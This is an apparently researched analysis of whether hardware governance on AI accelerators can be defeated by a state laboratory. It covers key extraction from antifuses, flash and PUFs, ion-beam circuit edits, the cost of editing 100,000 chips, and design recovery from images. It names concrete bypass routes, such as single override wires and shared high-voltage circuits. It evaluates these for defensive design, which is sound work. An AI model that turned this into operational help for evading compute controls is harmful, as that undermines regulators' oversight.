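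Raspberry Pi released a revised chip in 2025 that fixed most of the weaknesses the contest exposed, but not this one, according to the company's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*. In November 2026, *Shoot on (Core)Sight* reported recovering a 128-bit test secret from the revised chip with laser pulses, using equipment that cost about $250,000.

Another winner, Aedan Cullen, read the same memory without an ion beam. He cut the memory's power at the right moment during start-up, which made the chip misread its security settings and allow debugging, and he could then read out the contents. Strong storage therefore protects little if an attacker can make the rest of the chip read it out. This kind of attack also leaves the chip working.

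IOActive had not tried its method on other antifuse designs or process nodes when Raspberry Pi announced the results. Zonenberg and colleagues expect it to apply widely, which is plausible because a blown antifuse has to conduct to work. But the contacts on a 5 nm-class chip are about 25 nm wide, and nobody seems to have shown publicly that an ion beam can read them before it wears them away.

### Flash and battery-backed memory

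Flash memory stores a bit as electrons trapped in an insulated part of a transistor. Old cells hold about 100,000 electrons and modern ones fewer than 1,000. Ordinary delayering shows the transistor but not the charge, so many designers trusted flash to store secrets.

In *Reverse engineering Flash EEPROM memories using Scanning Electron Microscopy* (2016), Courbon, Skorobogatov and Woods read a chip's memory from the back. They removed all the silicon down to an insulating layer 10 nm thick, just below the trapped charge, and scanned that layer with an electron microscope. The charge affects how many electrons come back, so cells holding a 1 looked different from cells holding a 0. On a microcontroller made in a 0.35-micrometre process, they captured 640 bytes in 9.5 seconds. At that speed, reading the whole 32-kilobyte memory would take about 8 minutes. Preparation took another half a day,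 and setting up took several days.

The method also worked on a smartcard-type chip made in a 0.21-micrometre process, though the team had to limit the number of scans because too many made all the cells look alike. It worked much less well on a third chip, which had one transistor per cell instead of two. The images showed some variation in charge, but the team couldn't easily tell the 0s from the 1s.

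Skorobogatov and Vertal (2026), in *World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM*, used this approach on a burnt memory chip from a van's airbag controller. They practised on blank chips, then read all 16 kilobytes of the original and used the memory's error-correcting codes to confirm that every bit was right. They had only one original, so their success is better evidence of reliability than success with plenty of spares would be. The laboratory equipment cost several hundred thousand euros. The chip was made in a 130 nm process, but they expect chips made in smaller processes to be harder to read.

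Adding flash memory to an advanced processor requires extra manufacturing steps, so designers rarely do it. In one 90 nm process, it needed eleven additional masks, the stencils that define a chip's layers. An accelerator's firmware is therefore usually stored in a separate flash chip on the circuit board, and an attacker can unsolder that chip and read it. If the firmware is encrypted, the accelerator itself has to hold the key.

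Battery-backed memory uses ordinary memory cells, which lose their contents when the power goes, so an alarm can wipe the key almost instantly and grinding the chip down is pointless. But the memory keeps its contents while most of the chip is off, as did the Xilinx memory that a laser read in 15 minutes. Krachenfels and colleagues cite a price of around $100,000 for such a laser setup. An honest owner also loses the key if the battery goes flat.

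### Physically unclonable functions

The most common physically unclonable function, the SRAM PUF, derives its key from the values that ordinary memory cells take when the power comes on. The two halves of a cell are meant to be identical, but one is usually slightly stronger, so the cell tends to start with the same value every time. The starting values of a group of cells form a fingerprint of the chip. Error correction compensates for the few cells that start with a different value, so the chip produces the same key each time.

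When the chip is off, these cells contain no burnt wires, punctured insulators or trapped charge, so the method that read the RP2350's antifuses would not work on them. The transistors still differ from one another, but nobody is known to have recovered a key by measuring those differences on an unpowered chip.

Once the power is on, the cells hold the fingerprint as ordinary bits, and an attacker can target both those bits and the key as it travels to the circuit that uses it. In *Invasive PUF Analysis* (2013), Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues applied laser heating to SRAM PUFs and registers. Lohrke and colleagues warn that the SRAM PUFs in FPGAs from Intel and Microsemi are in principle vulnerable to the laser attack that worked on the Xilinx memory.

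An attacker can even make a physical copy. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) used an ion beam to trim individual transistors on a second chip until its cells started with the same values as the first chip's. The copy gave an identical response, and its memory still worked. This was a proof of concept. Faking location reports wouldn't require a physical copy, since a cheap computer with the key can answer just as well. A copy would be more useful for fooling an inspector who tests the chip itself.

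Oren, Sadeghi and Wachsmann (2013) cloned SRAM PUFs on 65 nm chips without opening them. Their attack works because SRAM keeps its contents for a moment after losing power. If an attacker fills the cells with known values and cuts the power very briefly, only a few cells return to their natural starting values. Slightly longer interruptions reveal a few more each time, so the attacker can work out the pattern of starting values that serves as the chip's fingerprint. A chip that never lets outside code write to those cells would be much harder to attack this way.

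*Feasibly clonable functions* (2013) concludes that SRAM PUFs are only marginally more secure than ordinary key storage. This probably underrates them for an accelerator. Infrared light can't distinguish single memory cells on a 5 nm-class chip, and nobody has publicly reported probing one while it was running. A PUF that forces the attacker to work on a running chip instead of a powered-off one could therefore make the attack considerably harder.

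Some PUFs keep their values while the power is off. *Implementation and Analysis of Stable PUFs Using Gate Oxide Breakdown* (2018) describes one that applies a voltage to thin insulators, some of which break down only partly, and argues that this partial damage is much harder to image than a normal antifuse. That may be true, but IOActive's method detects leaking charge rather than damage. A partly broken insulator leaks less, so it might still resist that method, though this would need testing.

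### What each key unlocks

Suppose a state laboratory can read every type of memory on a chip. What it gains still depends on which key it finds there.

| Key | Where it is | What an attacker gains by reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Public key that checks licences | On every chip | Nothing, because it is not secret |
| A chip's own attestation key | On that chip | The ability to impersonate that one chip |
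| Secret shared across a product line | On every chip of that line | A class break |
| Private key that signs licences or firmware | With the manufacturer or regulator | No chip contains it, so there is nothing to read |

An attacker would want to replace the public key rather than read it. Antifuses make this hard because writing can turn a 0 into a 1 but not back again. If the chip stores a 256-bit digest of the public key, about 128 of the bits are already 1. The attacker would need a key of their own whose digest also has a 1 in all those places. A random key has about a 1 in 2^128 chance of this, so the attacker would have to alter the circuit instead.

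A chip's attestation key is less useful if extracting it destroys the chip. A smuggler who fakes location reports with a copied key still wants to use the accelerator, and IOActive's method would extract the key but destroy the accelerator. Optical attacks, probing with needles and methods like Cullen's are much more dangerous here because they can leave the chip working.

A dead chip's key has other uses. A company might send its model weights to any machine that can prove it is a genuine accelerator with its protections on, and a computer with the stolen key could pass that test. The computer could also sign false reports about what the accelerator had been doing. One of Petrie and Aarne's design goals is to stop anyone from falsifying such reports with a stolen key.

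Petrie's main off-switch design contains no secret, because its locks only check signatures. In case someone breaks the public-key cryptography, Petrie also proposes adding some locks that share a secret with the licensing authority. In one version, each lock would hold 10,000 random bits in antifuses, and a licence would have to include 50 of them chosen at random. Grinding down one chip to read these bits would not unlock any other chip if every lock had different bits. But the authority would need a list of all the secrets, and anyone who stole the list could unlock every lock of this type. GCHQ reportedly got SIM keys in much the same way.

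The private key that signs licences would be an even better target for a thief. A state that stole it through espionage or hacking would not need a chip laboratory. Petrie suggests splitting control of the key between several parties, keeping it in dedicated security hardware, and using different signing keys for different batches of chips.

### 100,000 chips with one key or 100,000 keys

Suppose a state owns 100,000 accelerators and wants to fake reports from all of them. Developing a way to read the key costs $20 million. Each extraction then occupies one machine for two days, costs $10,000 and leaves the chip working.

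If all the chips share one key, the state needs one extraction, and the total cost is $20.01 million, or about $200 per chip. If each chip has its own key, the state needs 100,000 extractions, which cost $1 billion on top of development, for a total of $10,200 per chip.

The higher cost might not deter a state by itself, since 100,000 accelerators at $30,000 each are worth $3 billion. Time is a bigger problem, because the extractions would take almost 550 years on one machine, or 11 years on 50, by which time the accelerators would be obsolete. To finish in a year, the state would need about 550 machines. At $5 million each, these would cost $2.75 billion, nearly as much as buying the accelerators again.

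Individual keys offer much less protection if extraction is cheap. At the Xilinx rate of 15 minutes and $75 per key, extracting 100,000 individual keys would cost $7.5 million and take ten microscopes about three and a half months. Individual keys force an attacker to repeat the extraction on every chip, but they don't make each extraction more expensive. They also don't raise the development cost, because a method developed on one chip works on the rest of its family.

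Giving each batch its own secret adds little protection. With one secret per 1,000 chips, the state needs 100 extractions, which cost $1 million and take 200 days on one machine.

Giving each chip its own key also makes it easier to recover from a break, because cancelling a key that 100,000 chips share would cut off every honest owner of those chips.

### When one key exposes everyone's firmware

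The strongest objection is that some secrets are the same on every chip, whatever the manufacturer does. The manufacturer could encrypt the firmware with a different key for each accelerator, but the decrypted program would be identical. A laboratory that extracted one key could read the program and search it for a flaw, which was the purpose of Sandia's work on Apple's processors. If the laboratory found a way to skip the licence check, it might be able to use that method on all 100,000 chips without opening another.

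The RP2350 contest shows how much damage such flaws can do. Contestants and a hired security team found three weaknesses in the chip's permanent start-up code. Customers could block two of them by changing settings, but fixing the third required a new version of the chip. Raspberry Pi sold more than half a million boards with the RP2350 in its first year. Exploiting any of the three weaknesses still required someone to disturb the chip at exactly the right moment, so each chip took some effort to attack, though not much.

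A state might not need to extract a key to find such flaws. Start-up code is often in mask ROM, which a laboratory can photograph, and other firmware may be signed but not encrypted. Keeping the program secret is therefore a weak defence, and it also hinders friendly researchers who might find the flaws first. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be open source, which would let outsiders check it before manufacturing begins.

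Using less code would also reduce the chance of mistakes. The signature check in each of Petrie's locks could be a fixed circuit of about 9,000 logic gates, small enough for experts to examine very thoroughly. A mistake in that circuit would still appear in every lock on every chip, so Petrie suggests mixing several different designs on the same die.

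## Can the governance circuit be cut out, and on how many chips?

Reading a chip's keys doesn't get an attacker past a licence check, so a laboratory would have to alter the chip itself. Chip makers routinely use a focused ion beam to cut and join wires in finished chips, a process called circuit editing. A state laboratory could probably edit one accelerator this way, but whether it could edit 100,000 depends mainly on how many edits each chip needs.

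### How chip makers edit a circuit

If the first samples of a new processor come back from the factory with two wires swapped, engineers can edit the circuit on a sample to test the correction before they pay for a new batch. A corrected batch takes six to eight weeks and costs $5 million to $10 million, according to *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020), a brochure from EAG Laboratories, which sells edits. An edit takes hours and costs hundreds or thousands of dollars. Circuit editing has been a critical step in Intel's debugging since 1989, according to *Exploring Neon GFIS Nano-Machining Applications in Circuit Edit*, by Tan, Hallstein and colleagues.

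The operator first opens the package and, if working from the back, thins the silicon. The operator must then find the right wire, which usually lies under other material. Software overlays the chip's design file on the microscope image, and the operator matches a few features that appear in both to align them. The machine can then move to any point in the design.

The beam then digs down to the wire. To cut it, the operator keeps digging until the beam has gone through. To join two wires, the operator opens a hole above each, adds a gas that leaves metal wherever the beam strikes, and draws a metal strip from one hole to the other. In an edit that EAG Laboratories shows, the operator first makes a large shallow opening, then four smaller windows inside it, and finally the cuts and the metal bridge.

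To disable a governance circuit, an attacker would often have to cut a wire and then reconnect it elsewhere. Suppose an accelerator's arithmetic circuits run only while a wire from the licence check carries a 1. Cutting the wire leaves the end leading to the arithmetic circuits connected to nothing, so those circuits may stop. The attacker also has to connect that end to something that always carries a 1.

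Edited chips can go back into ordinary use. *An Introduction to the FIB (Focused Ion Beam)* (2025), a conference tutorial, says that operators can edit finished modules for use in systems, and that for many basic changes the edited modules work essentially as the revised product will. Once an edit works, operators can repeat it on other chips. EAG Laboratories offers hundreds of copies of an edited chip, which its customers give to their software teams or their own customers.

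So making the same edit on hundreds of chips is already a commercial service. But these chips are mostly stopgaps until the factory delivers the corrected version, and nobody seems to have published how long an edited accelerator lasts at full power. The metal that the beam deposits also conducts much worse than copper. This hardly matters for a control signal that rarely changes, but it could be a problem for a wire that carries data at full speed.

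### Why edits fail

Even expert operators don't succeed at every circuit edit, according to Akerson's *Fundamentals of Circuit Edit* (2023). Akerson works for Thermo Fisher, which sells circuit-edit machines and so presumably has an incentive to report a higher success rate.

One cause of failure is digging in the wrong place. The wires are so close together that a small error in matching the design to the image puts the beam on a neighbouring wire. Operators can reduce the error by opening a window near the target and realigning to the structures there, but opening the window can damage the chip.

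The operator can also stop at the wrong depth. Copper wires are made of many small crystals, and the beam removes some faster than others. By the time it has removed the slowest ones, it may have cut through the insulation under the fastest and reached the next wire. If the operator stops too early, leftover copper may keep the wire connected. EAG Laboratories says that knowing when to stop takes great skill, since the machines are not fully automatic.

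An edit can also cut the right wire but still ruin the chip, because some ions travel past the surface they are removing and into the transistors. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Semiconductor Advancement and Time-To-Market Enhanced with New Circuit Edit Solution* explains that FinFETs, the type of transistor in current accelerators, have thinner insulating layers, so an edit is more likely to change how they perform. A gentler beam reduces the damage.

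Researchers seldom publish success rates for circuit edits. Novel, Demenev and Ferrario (2024), in *Research by Fondazione Bruno Kessler on Strategies to Improve the Yield*, report that editing recovered about 90% of the defective channels on a custom chip. This rate is per channel and comes from one unusual product, so it is weak evidence for the rate on an accelerator. A team that repeats one edit thousands of times should do better than 90%, but an accelerator's smaller features would lower the rate.

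### Whether an ion beam can edit a 5 nm-class chip

Petrie argues that accelerators made on nodes below about 7 nm have features too fine for most common editing tools, such as gallium beams, to resolve. If that were true, it would protect most governed chips without any special design. The founder of a company that sells tamper protection disagrees, saying that gallium beams can make edits down to about 7 nm and helium beams down to 1 or 2 nm. The founder adds that an attacker can avoid most of the wiring by going in through the back of the chip.

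Those figures look like spot sizes, the width of the beam where it hits the chip. The hole is much wider than the spot because some ions land outside the main spot, others knock atoms loose to the side, and a deep hole needs room for material to escape. In 2011, *Focused Ion Beam Circuit Edit* forecast that the 11 nm node would need holes less than 40 nm wide and a beam of about 1 nm to make them, which would make the hole up to about 40 times as wide as the beam.

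EAG Laboratories wrote in 2020 that the smallest hole its equipment could make was 100 nm on a side. The finest wires in a 5 nm-class chip repeat about every 30 nm, so this hole would cut through three of them. It would also cover about as much area as the H100 has per transistor. Petrie is therefore probably right that a common gallium machine can't cleanly cut one of the lowest wires in a crowded part of an accelerator. But the source Petrie cites for this, *Patterning in an Imperfect World* (Scheffler, Livengood and colleagues, 2016), is about the 14 nm node, where companies have been making edits for years.

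Attackers can get around the 100 nm limit by choosing where to cut. A signal that crosses much of the die usually travels on higher, wider wires for part of the way. EAG Laboratories says its methods work on any node as long as the operator can find a place with enough clearance, and that it has edited 7 nm chips for customers. The same brochure gives the 100 nm limit, so the company evidently doesn't think the limit rules out editing advanced chips. These are a vendor's own claims, and the brochure gives no success rate.

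Two other results are close to this scale. *FinFET Transistor Output Drive Performance Modification by Focused Ion Beam* (2020) describes a 12 nm chip with a timing fault caused by a circuit that delivered too much current. The team removed half of that circuit's area from underneath, which fixed the fault in the edited modules. In *Applications of the Cesium Low Temperature Ion Source*, Steele, Schwarzkopf and Knuffman report successful edits on 10 nm chips with a caesium beam, which has a very small spot. They work for zeroK NanoTech, which develops the caesium source. Most laboratories don't have one, because almost all focused ion beams on sale use gallium, according to a co-founder of the company in Semiconductor Engineering's *zeroK NanoTech*.

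There seems to be no public demonstration of an edit on a 5, 3 or 2 nm chip. The natural place to report one is ASM International's annual failure-analysis conference. The ASM International volume for 2024 contains a tutorial on circuit editing but no research paper whose title mentions such an edit. The 2025 session, ASM International's *FIB Circuit Analysis & Edit* (2025), had one paper, on wiring in the package. The programme for the 2026 session, ASM International's *FIB Sample Preparation & Circuit Edit* (2026), lists four papers about preparing samples and none about editing.

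The lack of published edits at these nodes could mean that editing has become too difficult. In *Focused Ion Beam Technology Challenges for Circuit Edit* (2016), Intel's Greenzweig, Drezner and Raveh were already hoping that finer beams would bring a "long-needed revitalization". The lack could equally mean that companies don't publish edits on their newest products. Thermo Fisher sells an editing machine for leading-edge chips and presumably has customers for it, so the lack of published edits is only weak evidence that nobody can make them.

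The founder's point about the back is sound as far as it goes. Nagata and Miki (2024), in *Si Substrate Backside*, also call the exposed silicon of flip-chips an emerging surface for physical attacks. But an attacker who comes from the back meets the transistors and the lowest wires first, and these are the smallest targets on the chip. The wide wires are on the far side. (Power wiring on the back will close this route on some future chips, including those made in TSMC's A16 process, which VLSI Symposium's *VLSI2026 Technical Tipsheet* (2026) says was due to enter volume production in the last quarter of 2026, and leave only the front, with *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data* (2026) expecting more than ten metal layers in the way.)

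A state laboratory can probably make one edit on a 5 nm-class chip at a location it chooses, but it is much less likely to manage thousands of edits in crowded areas that the chip's designer deliberately made hard to edit.

### What one edit costs

The same founder made the estimate of under $1,000 for one edit, assuming that it takes less than an hour on a university ion beam that costs about $100 to $350 an hour. The founder also allows about a day for preparation.

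The founder's company benefits if people think such attacks are cheap. The evidence for the day of preparation is also poor. It comes from Zonenberg and colleagues' work on reading antifuses, which involved no editing and destroyed the chip, whereas an accelerator has to survive preparation and then go back under a cooler. The hourly price is for a university's machine, and most universities don't have the kind that chip makers use on their latest products.

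But the estimate is not absurd. EAG Laboratories, which sells circuit edits, also puts the cost at hundreds or thousands of dollars, for work that includes 7 nm chips. It has a reason to make edits sound affordable, but customers can hold it to its prices. Its customers supply the design file, and the price doesn't include finding out what to edit.

Even if the estimate is ten times too low, editing would be well worth the money for a state, provided one edit per chip is enough. At $10,000 per accelerator, with everything included, a state with 100,000 locked H100s would pay $1 billion to unlock chips that cost about $3 billion.

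### Petrie's thousands of locks

If each chip has thousands of locks, which Petrie calls security blocks, one edit should never be enough to cut out the governance circuit. Each block checks licences independently and also does a small job that the chip needs, such as performing some of its additions or sending packets of data left or right depending on the first digit of their address.

Each block keeps a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random 128-bit number, and the regulator returns a licence signed for that number. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance. Each operation uses one unit, and the block stops working when the allowance reaches zero. Each licence works for only one random number, so the owner can't reuse it.

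This arrangement is called a deadman's switch. If a laboratory burns out a block, the chip also loses the additions or routing that the block performed, so the laboratory has to disable the licence check while keeping the rest of the block working. Petrie would put the two parts next to each other, so that an edit to one is likely to damage the other. A block could also keep several copies of its allowance, so that a single edit might not defeat it. Some blocks could go in places that are harder to attack, such as the logic layer inside a memory stack.

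The blocks would be small. Checking a signature takes roughly 9,000 logic gates, or about 40,000 transistors at four per gate, and the rest of the block adds very little. Ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million transistors, or about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

Ansari says this budget "appears tight". A real block would need circuits to detect voltage glitches. It might also need random masking and calculations that always take the same time, so that an attacker can't learn anything from its power use. Experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests such protections take a lot of chip area and design effort.

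That criticism of the figure is fair, but it matters little for the design. Masking and constant timing protect secrets, and Petrie's main type of block holds none, so it needs neither. The glitch detectors are harder to omit. Even if hardening made every block five times as large, 10,000 of them would take 2.5% of the transistors. A manufacturer could also use 2,000 of the larger blocks and stay at 0.5%.

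The design effort may be the bigger drawback. Petrie concedes that thousands of blocks could complicate the chip's layout, and that a flaw in the blocks could stop honest owners from using the chip. Nobody has publicly built an accelerator with even one such block.

### The arithmetic for 100,000 chips

Suppose a state wants to free 100,000 accelerators from governance and each edit takes an hour. One edit per chip would take 100,000 hours, or about 11 years on a single machine running day and night. Petrie expects that an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks, which means at least 5,000 edits per chip if each chip has 10,000 blocks. Editing all 100,000 chips would then take about 57,000 machine-years.

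The risk of ruining a chip also grows with each edit. If each edit succeeds 99% of the time, a chip that needs 1,000 edits has about a 0.004% chance of surviving (0.99^1000).

| Edits per chip | Machine-years | Chips left if 90% of edits succeed | Chips left if 99% succeed | Chips left if 99.9% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 90,000 | 99,000 | 99,900 |
| 10 | 110 | 35,000 | 90,000 | 99,000 |
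| 100 | 1,100 | 3 | 37,000 | 90,000 |
| 1,000 | 11,000 | 0 | 4 | 37,000 |
| 5,000 | 57,000 | 0 | 0 | 670 |

To make one edit on every chip within a year, the state would need about 12 machines. At $5 million each, they would cost $60 million, or 2% of what the chips cost. Ansari's claim that editing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible therefore looks wrong for a chip that needs one edit. Petrie's design would require 5,000 edits per chip. Making them within a year would take 57,000 machines, far more than exist, at a cost of about $285 billion, so the claim looks right for that design.

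At about 50 edits per chip, the machines for a one-year programme would cost as much as the accelerators. A state that can't buy accelerators at any price might spend more than that, and it could reuse the machines. Even so, a design that forces a few hundred edits would probably be enough today, and the thousands that Petrie's design forces leave a margin in case attackers get faster.

### Which assumptions matter most

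The hour per edit is a guess, and a team with a good routine would probably be faster. Much of an editing session is spent finding the place and deciding when to stop, and software could do both. The ASM International volume for 2025 includes a paper on aligning design files with chips below 5 nm, although for optical work. But even at one minute per edit, 5,000 edits on each of 100,000 chips would take about 950 machine-years. Finishing in a year would require $4.8 billion worth of machines, which is more than the chips cost.

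The assumption that one failed edit ruins the whole chip is much weaker. Large processors contain many copies of the same core, and manufacturers already sell chips on which some cores don't work. The H100 has 144 cores on its die, and Nvidia sells it with at most 132 switched on. Suppose 1,000 edits are spread evenly over 132 cores and a failed edit disables only the core it is on. Each core then needs about eight edits. If 99% of edits succeed, about 93% of the cores survive, and the state has 100,000 slightly slower accelerators instead of four fully working ones. Even with 5,000 edits per chip, about two-thirds of the cores would survive.

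Some failures would spread further, for example if the beam connected a power wire to ground. Designers could also put many of the blocks in parts that all the cores share, such as the circuits that move data to and from memory, where one failure would stop everything. But the figure of 0.004% makes Petrie's design look safer than it may be. The time the edits take is a better reason to trust it, because accepting dead cores does not speed up the edits to the others.

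The success rates are guesses too. A chip maker with its own editing team could measure them by putting a few hundred security blocks on a test chip and asking the team to defeat as many as it can. Running the test both with and without giving the team the design file would show how much keeping the layout secret reduces the success rate.

The table also assumes that the attacker edits the blocks one at a time. A disturbance of the supply voltage reaches many blocks at once and needs no ion beam. Petrie proposes that different blocks run their checks at different, random moments, and that designers add detectors that reset the allowance. A chip's owner might also write software that uses only the parts no block controls. Petrie would have auditors check the layout to confirm that every path for calculations and data passes through several blocks.

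### When one edit would be enough

Ten thousand blocks protect a chip no better than one if a single wire can override them all. A manufacturer might well add such a wire, because factories have to test a chip before anyone has issued a licence for it, and the easiest way would be a test signal that makes every block allow everything. An attacker who found that signal could switch it on permanently with one edit, which would put the state back in the top row of the table.

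A less obvious example in Petrie's paper involves an alternative type of block that doesn't rely on random numbers. It identifies each licence request by the block's number and a counter, which it advances by writing to antifuses. These writes take a high voltage, which several blocks would probably get from a shared circuit. Petrie acknowledges that an attacker might disable that circuit. The counters would then stop advancing, and an old licence might work repeatedly in every block that shares the circuit, unless the blocks confirm that each write has succeeded. Giving every block its own random number generator avoids this problem.

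Shared parts like these are easy to miss because each block looks independent when an engineer examines it alone. An auditor would have to trace everything the blocks share, including clocks, power supplies, reset signals and test circuits, and work out what would happen if an attacker forced each one to a fixed value.

An attacker's edits are easy to find afterwards, but only if inspectors have access to the chips. Editing a chip from the back leaves a trench in the silicon, which an inspector could see with an infrared microscope after removing the cooler.

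Accelerators already on the market have no security blocks, so any licence check on them would have to run as firmware on their existing security hardware. Petrie warns that a sophisticated physical attack on such a scheme could target a single point of failure. If such a point exists, an ion beam can reach it, and a state knows where to cut, the state could free 100,000 of these chips from the check in a year with about a dozen machines.

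## Can the full design be recovered from images?

An attacker who wants to cut out a governance circuit has to know where it is, and a state that wants to manufacture the chip without that circuit needs the whole netlist, which lists the chip's gates and the connections between them. Both can get this information from dead chips by removing the layers one by one, photographing each, and converting the photographs into a netlist. Nobody seems to have published a complete netlist of a chip anywhere near the size of an AI accelerator. Recovering only the governance logic is a far smaller job, and a state laboratory could probably do it.

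### From photographs to a netlist

An electron microscope can photograph only a small area at a time, so it covers each layer with a grid of overlapping images. Operators use different detectors for different layers, according to a March 2026 review of 187 papers by Karadağ and colleagues. For metal wiring, they collect electrons that bounce back out of the material. Metal returns more of these electrons than the insulator does, so it looks brighter. For transistor gates, they collect slower electrons that the beam knocks out of the surface, which show the surface's shape.

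Software then stitches the images together by finding where the overlapping parts of neighbouring images match best. Small errors can add up along a row. If each image is 70 micrometres wide, a row across the H100's die contains about 400 of them, and an error of 1 nm in the same direction at every join would put the last image 400 nm out of place. That distance spans more than a dozen of the finest wires. Stitching programs therefore make a second pass that adjusts many images at once.

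Software then stacks the layers by picking matching points on neighbouring layers and stretching one image until it fits the other. If the fit is off by one wire, every vertical plug in that area will seem to join the wrong pair of wires.

The laboratory must next identify the wires and gates in the images. Wires are easier because they are brighter than their surroundings. To identify the gates, analysts rely on the fact that designers build most logic from standard cells, which are ready-made layouts for small circuits such as a NAND gate. An analyst works out the function of each type of cell once. Software then slides a reference picture of that cell across the whole image and marks every match. Finally, it follows each wire through the plugs from cell to cell to produce the netlist.

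### Working out what the gates do

A newly extracted netlist has no names, comments or boundaries between modules. Engineers call it a "sea of gates". An attacker who wants to find the licence check has to reconstruct some of the structure.

Gates in the same module usually have more connections to one another than to the rest of the chip, so software can begin by looking for dense clusters. It can also find the registers that hold whole numbers, because the 32 bits of a number normally share a reset signal and have almost identical logic around them.

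The software then compares each group with a library of known circuits. A long chain of carry signals suggests an adder, for example, and a solver can prove that the suspected adder gives the right sum for every possible input. Control logic is less regular, but it contains loops, because a circuit's next state depends on its current one. Software can use these loops to reconstruct a diagram of the states and the conditions for moving between them. In a licence check, the attacker would look for the step that leads from "checking the signature" to "running".

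Most research stops well before this point. Karadağ and colleagues found that the later steps remain largely unexplored, and that in the last step experts still work out by hand what the recovered algorithm is for. Almost all the published methods also assume an error-free netlist, but netlists recovered from photographs always contain errors.

### What researchers have recovered

The best-known success is on the Mifare Classic, a contactless card chip used in London's Oyster card, among others. NXP had sold more than a billion of the chips. The cipher had been secret for 14 years when *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, by Nohl, Evans and colleagues, published it in 2008. The chip measured about 1 mm² and had six layers. The team polished off the layers with very fine sandpaper or polishing emulsion and photographed them through an ordinary optical microscope.

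The chip had several thousand gates of about 70 types, and template matching located the gates in under ten minutes. Nohl and colleagues didn't try to rebuild the whole design. They knew that the cipher needed a 48-bit register and a number of XOR gates, and they found both in one corner of the chip, next to what looked like a random number generator. The cryptography was equivalent to only about 400 simple gates.

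They traced the connections between these gates by hand and caught their mistakes by checking the work twice and testing whether the circuit had the statistical properties of a cipher. They left out the control logic and filled that gap by experimenting with a card and a reader. Once they had the cipher, an array of 64 FPGAs could try every possible key in under 50 minutes.

This is a good model for an attack on a root of trust. The attacker knows roughly what the circuit must contain, can ignore nearly everything else, and can check guesses on a working chip.

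*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023) is the best test on larger and newer chips. In it, Puschner, Moos and colleagues compared four chips with their design files. Moos had designed the chips and had a factory make them. He then made ten small changes to each design file by adding or swapping logic cells, and the rest of the team tried to find the differences.

| Process | Area photographed | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Microscope time |
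|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2.09 mm² | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 1.85 mm² | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 1.05 mm² | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 0.96 mm² | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

All three misses were cells that Moos had swapped for similar ones. On the 28 nm chip, a single hair or speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

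The team's task was much easier than recovering an unknown design. The software only had to check whether each cell matched the design file, and the team photographed only the lowest layer, so it never had to trace the wiring. But its equipment was fairly modest. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, pointed out that some electron microscopes are made specifically for photographing chips, and that working in a clean room would also help. A government worried about hidden circuits in imported accelerators could use the same method if the manufacturer gave it the design file.

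### Photographing 814 square millimetres

The H100's die is about 850 times the area of that 28 nm chip. At 5 nm per pixel, the finest wires in a 5 nm-class process would be about three pixels wide, and each layer of the die would need 33 trillion pixels (814 mm² divided by 25 nm²). If the beam spends 100 nanoseconds on each pixel, one layer takes 38 days, and 15 layers take about 19 months with one microscope or a month with twenty.

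The laboratory could save time by moving the beam faster, but the pictures would be noisier. At 20 nanoseconds a pixel, which Raith's chip scanner may achieve, the microscope would collect only a fifth as many electrons from each pixel. The laboratory could also use larger pixels for the upper layers, whose wires are much wider. If only the lowest five layers need 5 nm pixels and 20 nm is enough for the rest, the time falls from 19 months to seven.

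Imaging takes longer than the time the beam spends on the pixels, because the microscope also has to move the sample, refocus and photograph the overlaps between neighboring images. At the speed that Puschner and colleagues achieved on their 28 nm chip, one microscope would take 3.5 years to image one layer of the H100 and about 52 years to image 15. Fifty microscopes could finish in roughly a year. At about $1 million each, they would cost $50 million, and the laboratory could use them again for the next chip. Storage is a minor problem, because at one byte per pixel all 15 layers come to about half a petabyte, which fits on a couple of dozen large hard drives.

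Imaging time would therefore not stop a state determined to recover the design. Preparing 15 clean, flat layers across such a large die and correcting the software's errors both look harder.

### X-rays instead of delayering

X-rays can image the layers without removing them. The leading work comes from the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, which has a synchrotron, a ring-shaped accelerator that produces extremely bright X-rays. Its method, ptychography, forms the image with software instead of a lens. The beam hits the chip at thousands of overlapping spots, and a detector records how the X-rays scatter at each one. Because the spots overlap, the scattering patterns contain redundant information, and the software searches for the one structure that would produce all of them. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

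Levi and Aeppli (2022), two of the project's scientists, describe its early results. In 2017 the team published images of the wiring in a 22 nm Intel processor. The team had to cut out a cylinder 10 micrometres wide because the X-rays penetrate only about 30 micrometres. In 2019 it published images of a 16 nm chip that it had left whole, tilting the chip so that the beam crossed its thin dimension. Imaging an area 40 micrometres wide took 60 hours, and the resolution of 19 nm is too coarse for the finest wires in an accelerator.

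In 2024 the institute reached a resolution of 4 nm, which is fine enough. Much of the remaining blur came from a slight wobble in the beam, so the team replaced each long exposure with a burst of short ones and corrected for the movement. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that collecting the data took 40 hours and that a synchrotron upgrade could in theory cut this to one. The sample, a piece of an AMD processor, was less than 5 micrometres across, according to eeNews Europe's *4nm 3D chip X-ray sets world record*.

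The H100's die has the area of more than 40 million such samples. At one hour each, they would take about 4,700 years. Even a root of trust of 1 mm² would take almost six years. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) write in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that such methods are too slow for inspecting chips on a large scale. They plan to speed them up by exploiting chips' regular layout. Levi and Aeppli expect better sources and optics to eventually make the beam up to 10,000 times brighter.

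A state that can destroy the chips it studies has little reason to wait for this. X-rays may be more useful to an inspector who suspects that someone has edited a particular spot on a chip and who must return it in working order.

The US programme RAVEN aimed to develop tools that could image every layer of a modern chip within weeks. It is unclear how close any of them came.

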